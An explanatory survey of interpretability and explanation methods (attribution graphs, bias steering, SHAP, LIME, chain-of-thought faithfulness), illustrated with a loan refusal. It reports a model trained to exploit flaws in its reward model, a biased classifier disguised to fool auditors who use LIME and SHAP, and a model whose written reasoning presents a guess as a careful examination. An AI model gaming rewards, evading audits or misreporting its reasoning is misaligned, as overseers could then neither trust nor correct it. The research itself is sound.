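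The researchers also checked whether the graphs predict what happens when someone interferes with the original model. Features with more influence on each other in the graph tended to have larger effects on each other in the model, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. But the replacement model's response to a change drifted further from the original's with each layer.

Fixing the attention patterns is a particular problem for explaining decisions about people. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers. A loan refusal probably depends on attention in the same way, since the model has to match facts in the file with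 a lending policy written elsewhere in the prompt.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Suppose the hospital stay would normally have activated a feature for excusable lateness, but something in the letter suppressed it. That suppression could be the whole reason for the refusal, and the graph would not show it.

Since then, researchers have worked on several of these gaps. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, collaborated to replicate and extend the method. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that read images as well as text, though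 human experts still have to work out the final diagram.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether tracing a model's circuits requires autoencoder features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They looked for a small set of neurons that would preserve the model's preference for the right verb when all other neurons were set to their average values, and whose removal would destroy that preference.

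About 200 neurons did both almost perfectly, which is no more than the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier researchers had measured the output of the whole MLP layer, where the neurons' activations are already mixed together. Measuring the activations before they are mixed made the set about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. Using neurons also avoids the error terms that a replacement model introduces.

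This weakens the case for autoencoders more than it helps us label a model's parts, because a neuron can be essential to verb agreement and still respond to many other things in other texts. Choosing between "is" and "are" is also a much narrower task than judging a loan application.

Other work speeds up the tracing. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. At that rate, graphs for the 1,400 humanities grants would have taken at least 1,400 hours to read. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features instead. On questions about capitals like the one above, it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers also used it to annotate 1,000 graphs of text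 from Wikipedia and had another model flag the interesting ones for people to review. *ADAG* (2026) is also an attempt to automate the descriptions. Automatic labels do not recover anything the graph has missed, so it is less clear whether a larger share of prompts now yields a satisfying account.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, describes a different approach that uses no fixed list of features. It trains one language model to describe a list of activations in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activations from that description. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

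The descriptions are easy to read, but they include made-up details. If a passage mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a particular king who does not appear in it. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. So they read the descriptions for themes and check them by other means. Getting the theme right is not enough for a loan file, where the outcome can depend on whether there was one late payment or two.

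### A test on hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used knowledge of a model's internal parts to correct bias in hiring. Their work is a better test of whether interpretability helps with high-stakes decisions than examples about capitals and verbs.

Researchers gave language models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the name, so the same CV appeared to come from a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In the simple version of the test, these warnings worked, and the bias was close to zero.

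The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also instructed the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates now reached 12%, even with the warnings in place. In every model that showed bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The difference for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2% to 11%.

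The bias was hard to predict from the prompt. When the prompt described Meta's culture and allowed only a yes or no answer, three leading models of the time showed racial differences of 6% to 9%. The differences disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt also asked for the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but removing it had little effect.

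The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's reasoning for any of these CVs.

The internal correction relies on the finding that a language model often represents a concept as a direction among its activations. To find the direction for race, the researchers ran each model on artificial examples about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model was reading a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

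v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the list of activations at one token and u is the direction, scaled to length one. The product v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, then m is 3. CVs that score 3.8 and 2.1 would both move to 3, while the part of v at right angles to u stays the same. The researchers applied the correction at every token and every layer.

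The correction reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every case tested, and usually to below 1%. Scores on a broad multiple-choice exam, used to measure general ability, fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. A cruder correction, which set the measure to zero instead of the midpoint, could leave Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. This suggests that the direction also had other functions in those models.

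The correction also worked when the CVs had no names. When the researchers added membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The correction for race sharply reduced this preference, although the researchers had built it from examples that did not mention these colleges. The preference could have reflected differences in the colleges' prestige, so this reduction is useful evidence that the models were inferring race.

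For a lender, this comes close to deleting the postcode column from a fixed list of inputs, which is otherwise hard to do with free text. The correction needed only one direction per characteristic and no account of the rest of the model, so a partial decomposition can be useful. But the researchers found the bias by comparing the models' outputs for different CVs, without examining their internals, and they had to know which characteristic to look for. The correction also requires access to the model's activations, so they could apply it only to the four open models. They tested two racial groups and two genders, generally without a detailed job description. The method does not give a rejected candidate the reason for the rejection.

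### Knowing what training will produce

Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure, whether or not anyone understands the finished model. If the lender fits its scorecard by logistic regression, and no input duplicates the others and no combination of inputs perfectly separates the good payers from the bad, training provably settles on a single solution. Two teams with the same records will then get the same scorecard. Lipton notes that this guarantee gives some confidence when a system has to retrain itself on new data without supervision. The lender cannot learn from the proof what the weights will be, or whether the scorecard will predict well if the economy changes.

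The usual procedure for building a tree is also easy to follow. At each node, a program tries the available questions and keeps the one that best separates the past cases. The resulting tree is not very stable, since adding a few records can change the first question and everything below it.

The developers of a language model know its training procedure in full detail. They choose the data, the number of parameters and the rule for adjusting them, and can often forecast roughly how well a larger model will predict text. But training starts from random weights, and nobody can prove that it will settle on one solution. Developers also can't derive from the procedure how the model will treat a covering letter that mentions a hospital.

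Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method and found descriptions suggesting that the model represented the user as a non-native speaker of English. These descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The developers found this cause only after the model had started replying in the wrong language.

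A model's internal workings can surprise researchers even when its developers set out to produce a particular trait. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers expected the features for these flaws to be active only when relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. The strongest influence on the soup answer came from a separate route, which ran directly from general cooking features to chocolate.

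Lipton remarks that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a language model therefore loses none of this transparency, though it does lose some if it replaces a scorecard.

### If every part had a name

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and can correctly name every feature in the lender's language model. The loan officer asks why it refused the applicant. If the model averaged 235 active features per token, as Haiku does, a 600-token file would give about 141,000 in total. Removing the least important nine-tenths would still leave some 14,000. Each feature would be described in plain words, like the questions in the large decision tree, but the officer would not have the short path that makes the tree usable.

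Someone has to shorten the list of names, because the output of autoencoders and attribution graphs is still complex, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. Lindsey and colleagues call their own diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". A summary for a loan officer would be a new claim about the model, and it could be wrong even if every name in the full list were right.

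In practice some names will be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5. They could discover the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of numbers up to 99. The same kind of test is impossible for covering letters, because nobody can list them all.

But even a correct summary would show the officer only what influenced the model, for example that features for late payments raised the probability of refusal and features for illness lowered it slightly. It would not settle whether a lender should hold a late payment against someone who was in hospital at the time, which is a question about lending. Similarly, only the lender can explain why the scorecard's ten-point deduction for a late payment is fair, even though anyone can see the deduction.

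The officer would probably learn more from the answer to a narrow question than from a full list of parts. For example, an engineer could suppress the features for the hospital stay and run the file again. If the probability of refusal stays at 60%, the hospital stay probably didn't affect the model's result, and the officer has a good reason to read the letter before confirming the refusal.

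## Explanations produced after the decision by outside methods

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after the decision is made, and it need not show how the model works. The methods in this section use a separate program to produce the explanation, rather than prompting the model for its reasons. Many post-hoc explanations come from experiments that change the input and don't require access to the model's activations. For example, someone can remove a sentence about a hospital stay from a loan file, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

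### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. A simple score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. The logistic regression gave the loan applicant a repayment probability of 0.75. Its gradient for late payments is −0.11, so the predicted gain from one fewer late payment is 0.11. The actual gain is about 0.10, because the curve flattens as the probability rises. For an image, a program can compute the gradient for every pixel and display the results as a saliency map, in which the most influential pixels are brightest.

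Gradients are less useful when a model is nearly certain, because small changes to the input then barely affect the output. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and moves towards the real input in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, so it marks regions instead of single pixels.

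LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only the model's outputs. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, give its objective, which is to find the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and x′ is an altered copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, so g has to match f mainly in that neighbourhood. The weights in g are the explanation, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses.

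Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine adding an applicant's features to an empty file one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins the file. With d features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Twenty features have about a million possible sets, so SHAP, the usual software for calculating these values, often estimates them from a sample.

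Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide how to define v(S). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as often the most consequential choice in the method. If an applicant's debts are present but the income is absent, the program can fill in a fixed income, draw one at random from all applicants, or draw one from applicants with similar debts. Drawing from all applicants may combine large debts with an income too low for anyone to have borrowed that much. The three choices can give different scores for the same decision.

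### Two lenders with the same scores

Two hypothetical lenders look only at whether an applicant has a steady job and a clean payment record. One requires both, and the other requires at least one. An applicant who has both applies to each lender, and both approve. In this example, 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal, and an absent feature counts as one the applicant lacks.

| Features present | Lender that requires both | Lender that requires either |
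|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Steady job only | 0 | 1 |
| Clean record only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

At the lender that requires both the job and the payment record, adding the job to the file before the record changes nothing, while adding it after turns a refusal into an approval. The job's Shapley value is therefore (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or one half. At the lender that requires either, adding the job first secures approval and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is (1 + 0) ÷ 2, again one half. The payment record also has a value of one half at each lender.

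If the applicant then loses the job, the lender that requires both will refuse, but the lender that requires either will still approve. An applicant who has only the Shapley scores can't tell which lender they are dealing with.

Another baseline would distinguish these two lenders. Suppose half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the other, and the program draws absent features from that population. Each feature then scores 3/8 at the lender that requires both and 1/8 at the other lender. But the applicant would have to know how to interpret these scores, and it would be easier to ask what the lender would decide without the job.

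In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A method can measure a feature's effect alone, its effect when all the other features are present, or something in between. The effect of a job alone is 0 at the lender that requires both a job and a clean record, and 1 at the other lender. When the applicant also has a clean record, the effect is 1 at the first lender and 0 at the second. The Shapley value averages these effects, so it is the same for both lenders. Herbinger and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into regions where such interactions are weak. Among applicants with a clean record, for instance, the job fully determines the first lender's decision and has no effect on the second's, and all three measures agree.

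### Nearby files and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the input, such as an applicant's file, would have changed the decision. To compute one, a program searches for the file closest to the original that gets a different decision. It can do this by minimising a sum of two terms, which measure how far the new file's output is from the target and how far the new file is from the original. If the program can compute gradients, it uses them to guide the search. Otherwise it tries different changes and keeps the smallest that change the decision.

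The logistic regression would have approved the applicant it rejected if they had one fewer late payment, £3,500 less debt, or accounts just over three years older on average. Someone has to choose how the program compares pounds, years and payments, and that choice determines which change counts as the "closest". Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed file. The counterfactual is therefore true of the model, but it leaves out the other changes that would also have worked, and it may not help someone overturn a decision.

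Explanation by similar examples shows a loan officer past cases that resemble the new one, and their outcomes. The program represents each case as a list of numbers, either the inputs or the model's activations, and finds the lists closest to that of the new case. The officer might learn that four of the five most similar borrowers defaulted. This is easy to understand, but the officer still has to guess which of the shared characteristics affected the model's output. A related method looks for the training cases that most affected the output by estimating what the model would have produced if it had been trained without them.

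### Tracing a written statement to its source

A user may want to know which part of the prompt led a language model to write a particular sentence. Suppose the model's refusal includes the statement that two recent late payments point to difficulty with existing credit. A program can compute the probability that the model would write exactly those words, given the prompt and the text before them. It then removes one passage from the prompt and computes the probability again. A large drop suggests that the model relied on the removed passage.

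In the loan file, the payment record lists the late payments and the covering letter also mentions them. Removing only one of these passages may leave the statement almost as probable as before, just as losing one feature makes no difference at the lender that requires either. To find out whether the statement depends on them, the program has to remove passages in combination, and it can fit a linear model to the results, as LIME does.

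Some systems also have the model cite a source for each statement. The source may support the statement even if the model didn't use it. Suppose the model writes that debts above 40% of income are high and cites clause 4 of the lending policy. A reader can check whether clause 4 supports this by reading it. To check whether the model used the clause, someone could change the figure in it to 50% and run the model again. If the model still writes 40%, it probably got the figure from elsewhere, perhaps from other lenders' policies in its training data.

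A model can also base a statement on information that doesn't support it. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to write that their circumstances look unstable. A correct citation helps an officer check whether a statement is true, but an applicant who wants to know why the model refused needs evidence of what information it used.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

Researchers had produced many convincing saliency maps before anyone tested them thoroughly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, working from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared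 their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the weight randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Randomising the weights hardly changed the maps from the two failed methods, which looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores soon lost all relation to the original, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map, so someone judging by eye could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

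Later work questioned the test as well as the maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise passes the weight test easily, because two random patterns never resemble each other. When they blurred the areas that each map scored highly and measured how the network's output changed, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients. Part of their explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so anything that doesn't affect the lower layers' output should stay irrelevant.

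So passing or failing the 2018 test may not show whether a method is useful. The warning against judging maps by eye is better supported. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks on images and with differences in lightness, in which a feature's score depended more on how much it stood out than on whether it helped with the task. Whether the watermark was informative for a network explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's score.

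### Hiding a biased model

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could deceive an auditor who relies on LIME or SHAP. Their main example used COMPAS, a set of records on 6,172 defendants in Florida with scores for their risk of reoffending. They built a classifier that decided by race alone, then trained a detector to tell real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP create, which often contain combinations of values that no real person has. The combined system used race for records the detector classified as real and a meaningless extra feature for the rest.

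With LIME, the meaningless feature ranked first for every COMPAS record in the test set, and race ranked second or third only about as often as any other feature. With SHAP, the trick moved race out of first place for 84% of records. When the disguised system relied on two meaningless features, that fell to 67%, because SHAP's scores have to add up to the whole difference from the average prediction and tend to spread over several features. The disguised system matched the biased one on all the COMPAS records with LIME, but on only 91% with SHAP. On a German credit dataset, where the hidden bias was by sex, the trick succeeded for 91% of records with LIME and 85% with SHAP.

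The obvious defence is to make the altered copies more realistic. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) did this with programs that generate plausible records, which made both methods harder to fool. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looked for signs that a system treats altered copies differently, and could then recover the features that mattered. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, replicated the COMPAS result and found that multiplying the two methods' scores made the bias harder to hide. But they did not test the combination against a detector built to beat it, which a determined company would use.

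These defences make cheating harder but do not rule it out. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a company can still disguise an unfair model from an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model, even when the model's predictions are public. An auditor who suspects racial bias would do better to submit realistic files that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, as Karvonen and Marks did with CVs. Because the files are realistic, a detector for strange inputs would not flag them.

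Explanations are a poor measure of fairness even when nobody cheats. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which human rights articles a case involved, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not reduce the differences between demographic groups. But in all five training runs, it made the words that SHAP scored highest worse at reproducing the prediction on their own. An auditor who saw the explanations change could easily have concluded that fairness had changed too.

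### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial where a bankruptcy contributed to the decision according to one explanation but weighed against it according to another.

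The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same positions. For images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which scored patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

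In one study, practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

The two lenders show that some of this disagreement is harmless. Scores of 0, one half and 1 for the same job can all be correct, because they are answers to different questions. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement to how a method treats interactions and how it fills in absent features. This gives data scientists a better basis than habit for choosing a method, but only if they know which question they want answered. Agreement by itself proves little, since methods that agree can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes.

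More recent studies found that explanations also vary between models that are equally good. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of these pairs, at least one of the top three features differed. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so these differences are not necessarily a fault in the explanations.

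Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some of this variation is unavoidable when features are correlated. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so a model may rely mainly on one or the other, depending on the random starting point of its training. A faithful ranking of the features will then change from one training run to the next. Averaging the scores over many models makes them stable but leaves the two features tied. No method can be faithful to the single model, stable across runs and able to rank every feature at once. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability.

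A lender can still explain the model that made a particular refusal. But if the lender retrains its model while the applicant spends a year improving the factor that the explanation ranked highest, that factor may count for less in the new model.

### What a score cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score for income doesn't imply that more income would help an applicant. This holds for SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the score that its effect would get alone.

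Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives someone who earns £28,000 a score of 0.75 and the average person 0.60. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.15, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is the same whether the model's output rises or falls just above £28,000, so it does not show whether earning slightly more would raise this person's score.

The theorem covers models with many inputs and assumes two things. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the baseline lies outside that range. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the scores do work for linear models. The theorem does not cover the two lenders because their features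 are only yes or no, but they illustrate the same weakness.

Under these assumptions, take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case rates of being right when one or the other is true. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing does equally well. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant, then adjusts their behavior far away so that they get identical scores.

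This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on a real lender's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks and compared the attributions for 20 examples with how the model's output changed when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the feature mattered locally. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images.

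The researchers propose defining the question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether £2,000 more income would help, a lender can submit the file with the income raised by that amount. An attribution still correctly describes how the output differs from the baseline and which features account for the difference, but few applicants want to know that.

### What changes with language models

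Most of these results come from models that take a fixed list of features or an image and produce a single output. Every step of these methods is harder to apply to a language model.

Deleting words can change the meaning of the text that remains. If a program deletes "late" from "two late payments", the file now reads "two payments". Other deletions produce broken sentences that no applicant would write, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer. A score from such a test may therefore reflect the model's reaction to the damaged text.

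The model can also infer deleted information from patterns it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to studies in which models still classified a text as positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that expressed a feeling. If the lender deletes the applicant's debts and the model still answers "refuse", the debts may not have mattered, or the model may have inferred typical debts for someone with that income. Replacing the figure with a realistic lower one is a better test. But even realistic replacements can mislead if they contain patterns that affect the model's output, such as the style of its own generated text.

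Words also affect decisions in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that score pairs of words or longer passages, because scores for single words miss these combined effects. A list that ranks "late" and "hospital" highly doesn't show whether the model linked them, which is what matters for this applicant.

The remaining problem is what to measure. If the model writes only "refuse", a program can track the probability of that word. If it writes 300 words of reasoning first, a program could keep the reasoning fixed and vary the file, but the file might seem to have little effect because the reasoning already mentions the late payments and debts. If the model writes new reasoning for each altered file, the reasoning differs between runs, and only the final verdicts are easy to compare. Methods for explaining several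 tokens at once exist, as Sun notes, but the user still has to choose whether to explain the verdict, one sentence or the whole text.

Repeated runs take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Leaving out each word of a 600-word file in turn takes 600 altered files, or 12,000 runs at 20 runs each. A change in the refusal rate from 60% to 55% would still be too small to detect, because the difference between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The lender can do much better by testing a few passages it has reason to care about, such as the hospital stay, and running each version hundreds of times.

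### The case for approximations

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues against requiring post-hoc explanations for medical AI. A method such as LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs. The match is imperfect, because a simple model that matched perfectly could replace the black box. The factors given in the explanation may not be the ones that produced the diagnosis. Doctors who read it gain "ersatz understanding", the article's term for a false impression that they know how the system works. Two almost identical scans may also get different explanations, and an inaccurate explanation can hide the cause of a mistake.

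They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials of how a device performs when its users operate it. They also suggest letting people request the model's output for different inputs, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They make an exception for decisions about how to share scarce resources fairly, such as which patients get dialysis when there are too few machines. For those decisions, they would use a model that people can understand from the start, even if it is less accurate.

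*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, responds to the criticism that these explanations only approximate the black box. It argues that approximations can improve users' working knowledge of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

This is a good answer to the general complaint about approximation. A doctor who learns that a scan-reading system often reacts to surgical clips can be more careful with patients who have them, without knowing how the network detects a clip. Experiments with users are needed to test whether explanations make teams more accurate, and a poor approximation could improve accuracy even when a close one does not.

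The argument about justification is strongest where it matters more whether a reason supports the decision than whether the model used it. If a saliency map draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow on the lung, the radiologist can examine the shadow and give it as the reason for a biopsy. The reason is sound if the shadow looks like a tumour, whether or not the network relied on it. But a rejected loan applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what the model used.

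The defence also partly answers Krishna and colleagues' findings. Two approximate explanations can differ and both be useful if someone has tested them for the task, but not if they give a patient opposite advice. The defence does little to answer the other negative results. A saliency map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised does not approximate the model. Explanations of Slack and colleagues' disguised classifier approximate well how it treats altered records, but this doesn't help the people whose real records it classifies. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still applies to anyone who uses a SHAP score to decide what to change, even if the score helps them in other ways.

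Another practical argument for these methods is that they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* cites an investigation of hiring software that rejected applicants for a clerk's job if their CVs did not mention floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. A check for racial or sexual bias would not have covered this. An attribution that ranked "floor-buffing" near the top would have given the employer a reason to investigate, and testing a few CVs with and without the word would have shown whether it affected the decision.

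## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

A language model can also give its own account of a decision by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Users can ask for one with an instruction such as "think step by step", and developers train reasoning models to write long ones without being asked. If the lender's model writes half a page about debts and late payments and then "refuse", the text may convince the loan officer without accurately describing how the model reached its decision.

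### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the applicant's postcode raised the probability of refusal from 20% to 60%, but the model gives the late payments as its reason. This explanation is plausible, because lenders do worry about late payments, but unfaithful, because it leaves out the postcode's effect. Now suppose the model writes that it refused because the covering letter has no commas, and adding commas does change the verdict. This explanation is faithful, although most people would take it for a malfunction.

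Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. That would require knowing how the model reached its output, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary program that highlights random nouns and verbs when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun therefore treats usefulness to the user as a separate, third quality.

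Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful, yes or no. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They also warn that researchers who call a model "inherently interpretable" are making a claim that needs testing like any other. The same is true when the model shows its reasoning.

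### Four conditions, or three

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four conditions. The examples here come from the loan case.

| Condition | What it requires | How the reasoning for a refusal could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | The model would refuse even if the step about debts stated the opposite |
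| Causal dependence | The answer rests on the reasoning | The postcode settled the verdict and the steps only justify it |
| Completeness | The reasoning includes every critical cause | Debts and late payments counted, but so did the postcode, which the steps omit |
| Soundness | The steps meet the standards of good reasoning | The model divides the debts by monthly instead of yearly income |

For Barez and colleagues, a complete account can leave out the model's billions of multiplications as long as it gets the important causes and their connections right.

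Soundness doesn't seem to belong on the list. If the model divides £12,600 by a monthly income of £2,333, gets 540% instead of 45%, refuses for that reason and writes exactly that, its account is accurate even though its reasoning is wrong. That account is also what the applicant needs to get the refusal overturned. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, but then call the four conditions "jointly necessary". They include soundness because people sometimes want a model whose reasoning they can follow and learn from. That is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether the model's account is accurate.

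*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and gave the correct answer, n = 1. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a separate chat, it classified the step as invalid. The step is unfaithful because it presents a guess as an examination. If the model had written that it tried one case and guessed, its reasoning would have been equally unsound, but faithful.

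Luo and colleagues use "unsound" in another sense, to describe an explanation that cites factors that had no effect on the answer. Such an explanation is unfaithful, which is close to what Barez and colleagues mean by a lack of causal relevance.

### Reasoning as a cause of the answer

Unlike a SHAP score computed after a refusal, a chain of thought can contribute to the refusal, because the model computes its verdict partly from the text it has already written. The presence of a sentence such as "the debts exceed the policy limit" may alone raise the probability of refusal.

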